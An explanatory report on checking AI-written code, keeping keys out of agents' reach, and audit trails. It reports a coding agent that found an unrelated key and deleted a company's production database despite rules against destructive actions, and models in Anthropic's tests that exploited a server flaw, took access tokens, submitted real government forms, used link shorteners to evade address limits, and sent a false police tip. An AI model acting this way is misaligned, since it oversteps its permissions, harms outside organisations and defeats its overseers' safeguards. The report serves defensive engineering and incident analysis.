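*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an "AI-generated" label changes how people review code. The researchers recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations and gave each four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. The code came from versions of two open-source projects that predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so people had written all of it. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt it had supposedly received. They rotated the labels, so some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one.

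An eye tracker recorded how long a participant's gaze rested on each passage and how far it jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label made participants look longer at complex code, adding about 5 seconds (33%) for one six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line one. It made no meaningful difference for very short passages and did not change the length of the jumps.

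In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said the label had not changed how they reviewed, though they still tended to glance at the labelled passages. Many participants believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye tracker showed only that they spent more time on it. A company that tells its reviewers to be "extra careful" with AI-written code may therefore get slower reviews that are no more thorough. But jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, and some participants may have spent the extra seconds thinking through a difficult line.

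The files contained planted faults, such as a wrong variable or function call, but Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found them. They measured attention and asked about trust, so the experiment can't show what share of the faults people caught.

In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately 37 students accepted or rejected six bug fixes for a Java charting program. They varied the labels giving each fix's priority and its author's seniority. The paper also mentions a comparison of help from a colleague with help from Copilot, but reports results only for these labels. Participants spent 43 seconds longer on high-priority fixes and rated their quality higher. They decided correctly on 70% of high-priority fixes and 63% of low-priority ones, and on 68% of fixes labelled as a senior developer's work and 65% of those labelled as a junior's.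 Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but with only 222 reviews, the study could easily have missed a real difference of seven points.

These reviewers did only moderately better than chance, which would give 50% accuracy. The result may not apply to professionals, and overall accuracy does not show what share of the bad fixes they accepted.

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis suggests why extra review time may not be enough. Programmers who write a change have to understand the existing code, or the change will probably fail. A reviewer can approve a working change without understanding it, and nothing in the process reveals this. AI models also tend to produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. Spinellis bases this argument on psychology and how the models work, and did not measure how many faults reviewers miss.

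### What maintainers rejected after the tests passed

Most teams run automated tests before a person reviews a change. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) whether maintainers would merge patches that pass such tests. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark uses tests to decide whether an AI agent has solved real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

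METR gave maintainers AI-written patches that had passed the tests, and they accepted between a third and a half of them. Because maintainers don't always agree with one another, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. Even after METR adjusted for this, about half of the AI patches were not good enough to merge.

The maintainers chose among three main reasons for a rejection:

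- **Core functionality:** the patch did not solve the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
- **Damage elsewhere:** it solved the problem but broke other code.
- **Code quality:** it was too long, for example, or did not follow the project's standards.

Tests can miss the first two kinds of fault because they check only the behaviour someone thought to test, so more tests would catch some of them. Tests of behaviour can't catch the third kind, because badly organised code can still give the right answers. It causes trouble later, when another developer has to understand and change it. The merge rate also didn't reflect some of the improvement between models. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about quality.

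A failed test was much more informative than a passed one. Maintainers reviewed 31 test-failing patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem.

The figure of one half is probably too high for current agents in ordinary use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each agent had one attempt, without the chance human developers usually get to respond to comments. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, which might have caught some of the damage to other code. They rejected 32% of patches that were good enough to merge, so their rejections partly reflect personal standards and can't be used as a catch rate.

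*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies, points to faults that are likely to get past tests. It cites a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers found most kinds of bug easy to diagnose, but had difficulty with misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and missed edge cases (unusual inputs such as an empty list). If an agent misunderstands a request and also writes the tests, the faulty code may pass because the tests are based on the same misunderstanding.

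### What scanners and AI reviewers can detect

Code can also work correctly and still be open to attack. Perry and colleagues found in 2023 that people working with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a later benchmark that tests models' code directly, in which attackers could exploit about half of the AI-written server programs that worked correctly.

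Many teams add a static analysis scanner, which searches the code for known patterns of flaws without running it. Some also ask an AI model to review the code. The checks use different information, so they tend to miss different flaws.

| Check | What it compares the code with | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Expected results for chosen inputs | Inputs nobody chose, poor quality, many security flaws |
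| Scanner | Known patterns of flaw | Errors of logic, flaws that depend on timing or on how the system is used |
| AI reviewer | Patterns learned in training, plus any requirements it receives | Rules that are rare in its training data or specific to one company |
| Human reviewer | Knowledge of the project and the reason for the change | Small details, especially in long or numerous changes |

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) show how narrow a scanner's patterns can be. They founded Cobalt AI, which makes a competing tool that uses a mathematical solver to look for an input that would trigger a flaw. One common flaw is in a line of code that reserves memory for n numbers of 4 bytes each. If the computer stores the total number of bytes as a 32-bit number, the total returns to zero when it reaches 4,294,967,296. When n is 1,073,741,825, the program reserves only 4 bytes for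 more than a billion numbers, and writing them would overwrite other data.

Six widely used scanners caught only 2 of the 90 flaws that the solver proved, both because of an unrelated warning about the same code. Cobalt's own tool selected the 90 flaws, so the comparison leaves out any that only the other scanners would find. The proof shows that some value of n causes the error, but not that an attacker could supply that value in a finished product. The 97.8% miss rate is good evidence of a gap in what scanners look for, but it does not measure how they perform on flaws in general.

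AI models did much better on the same flaws. When Blain and Noiseux asked each model to review its own flawed code for security, the models identified 70 of 89 flaws (78.7%). But all 89 programs were flawed, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers often judged correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

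AI reviewers also struggle with code that looks normal and is wrong only because it breaks an outside rule. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted such bugs and asked four AI tools to review each function five times. One bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught it every time, but the other three tools never did, and Claude described the swapped values as the correct rule in all five reviews. None of the tools ever caught another bug, which broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis.

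Claude had caught all five textbook bugs in an earlier round, so the difficulty came from the missing rule. Tests written from the rules caught every bug, but Zietsman had designed them for those bugs, and an ordinary team would not know which bugs to test for. The experiments were small, but they suggest giving reviewers the requirements along with the code. Human reviewers can use requirements too, as seven of Khojah and colleagues' participants did when they compared the labelled code with its prompt to see whether the AI had followed it.

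### Scanning and fixing code as a model writes it

A scanner can also run before anyone opens a pull request. Surikov (2026) built such a pipeline for Python code, described in *Securing AI-Generated Code*. A Claude model writes a program, and two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, examine it while the same model reviews its security in a separate request. The model then rewrites the program using the results and reference material on each weakness, and the scanners check the new version.

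Surikov ran 26 programming tasks ten times with each of four models, in two versions of the pipeline. After the model rewrote the code, the scanners reported 42% fewer findings if the model had received only the AI review and the reference material, and 57% fewer if it had also received the scanners' findings.

The 42% figure is more convincing, though smaller. In the other version, the model revised the code using warnings from the same scanners that then checked the result, so a rewrite could remove the pattern that triggered a warning without removing the danger. Neither version tested whether the programs still worked, so a rewrite that deleted a risky feature would count as an improvement even if the user needed that feature.

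Between 15% and 22% of rewrites, depending on the model and version, introduced at least one kind of finding absent from the first draft. An automatic fix therefore needs another scan, and preferably a run of the project's tests, before anyone merges it. Even with the scanners' findings, 25% to 35% of the final programs had at least one warning.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the cleanest first drafts, averaging 0.82 findings per draft against 1.09 for Sonnet 4.6, but after the fuller pipeline Sonnet averaged 0.48 and Opus 0.58. A team choosing a model for such a pipeline should compare the final versions, using a scanner that is not part of the pipeline.

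### When an AI auditor believes a wrong note

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how wrong scanner results affect an AI reviewer's judgement of code. They took 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each consisting of a version with a known security flaw and the repaired version. An AI model had to judge whether a function was vulnerable, sometimes with notes from an analysis program. The researchers made some notes false, either by reporting a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or by reporting an existing check as missing (a false alarm). They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model set-ups from four companies.

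False assurances reduced detection the most. One DeepSeek model caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true, but 64% when notes about the same operations contained false assurances. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, and four had significant drops of 13 to 19 percentage points.

False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. DeepSeek even cleared more of the repaired functions when given false alarms (79%) than when given true notes (67%). A note that a check is missing can prompt the model to look for the check, which it often finds, while a note that the check is present can prompt it to move on. The model disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%.

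The model could usually detect the false assurances when asked, in a separate request, to check each note against the code. It refuted 76% of them and 79% of the false alarms. This resembles automation bias in people.

Liu and Gao first tried rewording the notes as claims for the model to verify. This raised the catch rate from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to choose the wording. On new functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate verification step worked better. When they showed the auditor which notes the code contradicted, its catch rate on another new set of functions rose from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The extra step also doubles the number of requests.

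The researchers invented the false notes, so the experiment does not show how often real scanners make such errors. It also did not test a report that a scanner found nothing, which a reviewer could easily treat as an assurance too. If so, the AI reviewer would be more likely to miss flaws that the scanner had missed. True notes improved accuracy by only about 2 points, so a team may lose little by having the AI review the code before it sees the scanner's results.

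### Two checks that each miss 20% of flaws

A team with a scanner and an AI reviewer may know how often each misses a flaw. To work out how many flaws get past both, it also needs to know how often they miss the same ones:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose the code contains 100 flaws and each check misses 20 of them.

| Of the 20 flaws the first check misses, how many the second also misses | Flaws that get past both |
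|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 4% |
| 12 (partly shared errors) | 12% |
| 20 (identical errors) | 20% |

The second check catches 80 of the 100 flaws in every row, so the team can't tell from that catch rate which row applies. The combined miss rate can also fall below 4% if the second check is especially good at catching flaws the first one misses, which is a reason to combine different kinds of check.

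*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people independently wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain. People with similar training can misread a requirement in the same way.

AI-written programs also tend to fail in the same cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Combining three programs improved reliability only 43% as much as it would have if their errors were independent. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%.

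These figures give a rough estimate for an AI reviewer that uses the same model as the author. Suppose the author checks its own draft and misses 20% of flaws, and a new session of the same model then reviews the code and also has a 20% miss rate. If their errors were independent, the review would cut the remaining flaws from 20% to 4%, a gain of 16 points. If the same model achieved less than 30% of that gain, more than 15% would remain. If a different model achieved 43% of it, about 13% would remain. A team should not count on 4%, though the true figures could be quite different because the study measured combined programs, not reviews.

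Starting a new session removes one source of shared error, the earlier reasoning that made self-review unreliable in ALERT-BENCH. It can't give the model knowledge it lacks, such as the rule about medical codes.

### Whether the reviewer should be a different model

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested same-model and cross-model review in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 contest problems. The same model or the other one then read the problem and the draft and produced a final version without running the code. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each version worked.

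| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Programs that work after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two-thirds of its own failures, so same-model review can be useful. A different model was not always a better reviewer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke more working ones than it fixed failing ones. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence. Review also wasn't the best use of money here, since Claude alone solved 106 problems at about 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with a Claude review solved 104 at about 44 cents each.

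These reviewers had a complete description of the problem, which reviewers of ordinary code often lack. They also had to return a program, so a false alarm could break working code. A reviewer that could only comment would do less damage, but someone would have to read the comments.

To measure how much reviewers' findings overlap, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The overlap between two reviews was 52% when both came from the same model and 37% to 46% when they came from different models.

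This supports using a second model, but GPT-5.4 may simply have been better at reviewing. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, and a cheaper model from another company was no better than the original model. Song also could not verify where some of the same-model records came from, and excluded one batch because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them.

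Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, so a human reviewer would still have many to find. But people can make the same mistakes as an AI, as they did in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, so a reviewer who repeats the AI's search for bugs may add less than their own catch rate suggests. METR's maintainers found problems that the tests could not detect because they knew their projects' standards. Similarly, a reviewer who knows why a colleague asked for a change can notice that working code does the wrong thing.

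## Passwords and keys within an agent's reach: PocketOS, Nx and Amazon Q

Code review protects a live system only if every change has to pass through it. An agent that finds a working key can send commands straight to the live system without opening a pull request. This happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. A coding agent found a key in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's production database.

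### How the agent deleted the database

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it ran into a login detail that didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.

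The volume was on Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems, so the agent needed a Railway key. It went looking and found one that Crane had created to add and remove web addresses. The key could also delete production data. The agent sent a single request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More recent backups had disappeared along with the volume, as Railway had warned in its documentation. But Railway recovered the data from offsite copies it kept in case of disasters. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

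According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions unless asked. Nothing enforced those rules, just as nothing enforced the code freeze on Replit. Claude Code's auto mode has a rule against searching for other credentials, but Crane was using Cursor.

### What would have stopped the deletion

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the key covered Crane's whole account and that Railway carried out the request immediately. The two descriptions of the incident show several points where a different set-up would have changed the outcome.

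| What happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|
| The agent could read the key | Keeping the key in a separate program, or revoking it after the work on web addresses |
| The key worked for the whole account | A key that worked only in staging, or only for web addresses |
| Railway accepted the request without confirmation | Approval from a person, through a channel the agent could not use |
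| The deletion took effect at once | A 48-hour delay, which Railway's website already had |
| The recent backups vanished with the volume | A recent backup stored elsewhere, which the same key could not delete |

The delay and the separate backup would not have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS could have recovered much sooner.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower key was available. Crane wrote that every Railway key had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that customers could restrict a key to one project or environment, but admitted that the option was not obvious when creating one. A key restricted to staging would have protected the production database. But Crane's key was for managing web addresses, probably including those of the live service. Abdelwahab does not describe a project key that can change addresses but not delete storage. If Railway had no such key, even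 the narrowest suitable one might have allowed the deletion.

Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. But an agent can type a name, so a message to a person would be safer. The message would also have to describe what would be deleted, because the agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Someone who saw only that string could easily have approved the deletion, believing the volume belonged to staging.

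Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by agents and other programs. The delay protects whole volumes, but an agent can also erase data inside a database without deleting the volume. A customer who had done this by accident asked for the same kind of recovery on Railway's help forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, and was told that the two situations were very different.

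### The Nx attack

The PocketOS agent was trying to do its job, but attackers also look for keys on developers' machines. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool that developers install about six million times a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the company's account of the attack.

Nx's GitHub repository ran an automatic check on the title of every pull request. The attackers put commands in a title, and the check executed them with the repository's permissions. This gave the attackers a GitHub key that could change the repository. They used it to steal a key for publishing on npm, the registry where developers download JavaScript packages. Nx required its code owners to approve every pull request, but the attack didn't require merging one.

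The malicious packages searched developers' computers for secrets and uploaded what they found to public GitHub repositories. The attackers also tried to use AI tools already installed on those computers, such as Claude and Gemini, for some of the searching. These tools often have broad access to a developer's files, which makes them useful to a thief. The published accounts do not show how many secrets the AI tools found.

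*Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack* reports that GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning tools, counted 2,349 leaked secrets in 1,346 repositories. The malicious Nx packages were available for four hours. Two days later, the attackers used stolen GitHub keys to make victims' private repositories public, according to GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025).

The malicious Nx packages lacked the signed record of origin that legitimate ones carried. This helped Nx work out what had happened, but npm let people install packages without the record.

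Nx no longer stores a publishing key. Its release workflow proves its identity to npm each time, and a person must approve each release. GitHub gives other npm publishers similar advice about stored keys, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding The Github Recommendations For Npm Maintainers* (2026).

### The altered Amazon Q extension

A month before the Nx attack, someone added malicious code to Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds an AI assistant to Visual Studio Code. Amazon's build service automatically ran code from outsiders' pull requests, and such code could extract the service's GitHub key from memory, according to AWS (2025). The key's scope was inappropriate, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker used the key to change the extension's code, and the next release automatically included the change.

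iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports that Amazon first said the code had not affected users, then found that it had reached them. The code did no damage because the attacker had made a syntax error. A key without permission to change the extension's code, or a review comparing each release with the approved changes, would have been a more dependable safeguard.

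Amazon advised its customers to remove write permission from such keys unless it is necessary, and not to build outsiders' pull requests automatically. In January 2026, it disclosed a related weakness in four of its other repositories. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) explains that a filter meant to let only trusted accounts start a build could also accept an untrusted account.

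### How often AI-assisted code leaks keys

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

GitGuardian's best-known figure is that 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code's help leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. But the company's monthly figures for Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, in August. A 3.2% rate for the year would mean an average of at least 32 per 1,000, more than in the worst month. GitGuardian does not explain the discrepancy. Claude Code's commits probably did leak secrets more often in mid-2025, when they were also about twice as long, but by December the rate was 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people.

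Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched 8,933 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for text that looked like a password or key. It appeared in 0.9% of pull requests from agents as a group and 2.2% of people's. The rate was 0.5% for Codex and Cursor but 3.3% for Claude Code. However, Claude Code's rate represents only about 8 of 241 pull requests, and its pull requests were much longer than the others. The search also couldn't distinguish working keys from harmless examples.

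Keys also leak through agents' configuration files. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and some official setup guides show users how to put a key directly in the configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it tested them. It did not publish the number of files it searched, so these counts do not give a leak rate.

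These files can also weaken other safeguards. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public agent set-ups. In 2.5%, the settings approved broad types of command in advance, which could let an agent use any key it finds without asking. Of the set-ups with MCP configuration, 24.5% did not specify which version of an outside package to use. If attackers published a malicious version, as they did with Nx, such a set-up could install it automatically.

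Developers also share "skills", packages of instructions and code that agents can use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, tested 17,022 skills and found that 520 (3.1%) leaked secrets, 83 of them deliberately. Of the 1,371 accidental problems, 1,007 involved skills displaying secrets while running, usually in debugging messages that the developer had forgotten to remove. The agent reads this output, so someone could obtain a secret by asking the agent what the skill had displayed.

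### Why a deleted key can still work

If a developer commits a key on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday, anyone with access to the project can still open Monday's version, because version control keeps it. The developer can rewrite the history to remove the key, but this does not change copies that other people have already made. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed keys from their skills, the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies on GitHub.

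The developer therefore has to revoke the key so that the service refuses every copy of it, but many people don't. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that GitGuardian alerted an employee of the AI company xAI to a leaked key on 2 March, and that the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian told the company's security team. The repository disappeared from GitHub a few hours later, but that would not have stopped anyone who had already copied the key.

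More than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. This sample probably overstates how long a typical leaked key lasts, because it leaves out any that the owner revoked before GitGuardian's check. Leon, in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, followed 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub and found that 74% still worked after 31 days, a much shorter period than the title's "never" implies. GitGuardian and Leon's employer, Truffle Security, both sell scanning tools. The academic study *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found a similar delay on websites, where verified keys stayed public for an average of 12 months and their number fell by only 10% in the first month.

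Teams delay revoking leaked keys partly because revoking a key breaks every program that still uses it. GitGuardian notes that teams often leave a leaked key active because they don't know everything that depends on it. A team that keeps a list of where it uses each key can replace one much faster.

Even a revoked key may keep working for a while. The security company Aikido deleted Google API keys in ten trials and kept sending requests with them. The keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes after deletion and for up to 23, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. A team that revokes a key should also check the service's records for requests made with it after the revocation.

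### Five ways to limit the damage

Developers' machines may hold more keys than their owners remember. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines infected in the later Shai-Hulud 2 attack and found 33,185 different secrets. At least 3,760 still worked, and each of those appeared in about eight places on the same machine. More than half of the machines were shared build systems. Removing a key from one file is therefore unlikely to keep it out of an agent's reach, so a team needs several defences.

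| Practice | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that expire | Someone uses an old or forgotten key | An agent or attacker uses the key before it expires |
| Keys limited to one task | A key for one job does damage elsewhere | The agent makes a mistake within the permitted job |
| A broker that holds the keys | The agent reads, copies or displays a key | The agent asks the broker to do something harmful |
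| Scanning before each commit | A key enters the project's history | The scanner does not recognise the key |
| Revocation after a leak | Someone uses a copied key later | Someone uses the key before the revocation takes effect |

Keys that expired after one day would have limited the second stage of the Nx attack, because the attackers waited two days before using the stolen GitHub keys to expose private repositories. But many tools for agents still depend on fixed keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, which lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password.

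With a broker, the agent asks for an action, such as adding a web address, and a separate program attaches the key and sends the request. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a broker design that keeps the key out of the text the model reads. A broker that forwarded every request would still have let the agent delete PocketOS's database, so a broker also needs a list of permitted actions. Because it holds many keys in one place, it is also an attractive target for attackers. The paper cites a 2024 case in which Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models and apps, detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored there.

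Railway's own MCP server gives agents short-lived keys, stores none on the user's machine and offers only a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool. If it can also run commands, it can bypass the server by using an older key it finds on the machine, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that these limits mean an agent cannot "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

Scanners work best on keys with a recognisable format. They can miss ordinary passwords, and they can miss keys from new services until the scanner is updated to recognise them. GitGuardian attributes some leaks to this delay, including 113,000 keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025. A scanner that checks only code will also miss secrets in chat messages and support tickets. Of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside organisations in 2025, 28% occurred entirely outside code repositories.

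### What a restricted key and a human approval each guarantee

If a key works only in staging, the service refuses any request to delete a production database with that key, regardless of what the agent believes or how tired its user is. This holds only if the service enforces the restriction correctly and the agent has no access to a more powerful key. The restriction doesn't protect staging itself, where the agent could still delete a test database that a colleague needs.

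A person can judge whether a permitted action is also sensible, so they might notice that the colleague needs the database. But Anthropic's study of testers showed that requiring approval does not guarantee they will notice. Approval also protects only against requests that reach the approver. Nx's code owners could not reject the malicious packages because the stolen key let the attackers publish without asking them.

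A team should therefore restrict the keys first, then require approval for the dangerous actions that the work still needs. For example, the agent's normal key could be one that cannot delete anything. To delete a volume, the agent would name it, and a person would see which environment it belongs to, how much data it holds and when someone last used it. Approval would create a key that can delete only that volume and expires after five minutes. If the person approved the wrong deletion, the agent could destroy that volume but could not use the key on the backups or the rest of the account.

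## Audit trails: Anthropic's 2026 review of unintended actions

An audit trail records who or what took an action, on whose authority and with what result. It can help a team discover a mistake, repair the damage and prevent a repeat, though it can't stop a wrong deletion that a person has already approved. It only helps if someone reads it and acts on it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during a test. Anthropic had a record of the test, but took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police.

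### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic found the tip by reviewing transcripts, which record what a model received, wrote and did during a run. It began the review on 23 July with its cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice target and should have no internet access. The company stopped all these tests the same day, after finding that some models might have reached the internet.

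The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

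Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. Claude's review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million, so people could have read only a small sample.

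Anthropic also looked for less serious cases, including in tests that deliberately allowed internet access, and published the results on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company did not disclose how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so nobody outside it can calculate how common the incidents were (Rijo, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, 2026).

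### What the October review found

In most of the cases, a model could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes examples of four kinds:

- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that would return any file, read the script's own code, and used a flaw in it to run commands and finish the calculation.
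- An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but submitted a form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.
- Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings that a local government's property map sends to browsers. It used them to get public data that normally costs a fee.
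- Several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, which Anthropic had set to block attacks and other unwanted actions.

The affected organisations might not have noticed some of this in their own records. For example, the property map's server received working tokens, so its log may have looked normal, but Anthropic's transcript shows where the model got the tokens.

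Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and did not name the agency whose form the unreleased model submitted. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that, according to a State Department official, an Anthropic model submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and another in May 2026. The department processed none of them. Anthropic notified the department on 8 October 2026, about 14 months after the first applications.

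### Why the police waited 81 days

Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. On a page about the murder, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

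| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Haiku 4.5 submits the tip | 0 |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review, starting with cybersecurity tests | 5 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that delay was in detection. The police would still have waited 72 days if Anthropic had contacted them on the day it discovered the tip. Looking for break-ins first was reasonable, but it left less serious cases unread for longer.

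The police also had a record of the submission, which they found in the website's tip records after Anthropic's call. It had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Officials did not explain why the filter caught it, so a similar tip might get through, and investigators could spend weeks on a false lead before Anthropic warned them.

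After learning of the tip, Anthropic ended the automated test and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring was reliable.

An alert can bring a person in much sooner than a later search can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But an alert works only for behaviour that someone thought to look for. In the test that produced the tip, the model was meant to visit real websites, so a rule about unexpected internet access would probably not have flagged it.

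A legal duty to report has a similar limit, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. A White House task force responded to the October disclosures by telling AI companies to report incidents immediately, though PJ Media notes that the task force's statement gave no penalties for not reporting. The rule would do little about the 72 days unless it also required companies to search their records.

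### What a useful record contains

If an agent deletes the wrong storage volume after a person approves the request, the audit trail should let an investigator work out whether the agent, the approver or the approval prompt was at fault.

| What to record | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "Fix the login error in staging" | Whether anyone asked for a deletion |
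| The agent and the person | Agent session 81, started by Priya | Who gave the task and what carried it out |
| The evidence the agent saw | The error message and settings file, as they were then | Whether the agent had reason to think the volume was disposable |
| The exact command | Delete volume 7f3a | What the agent tried to do |
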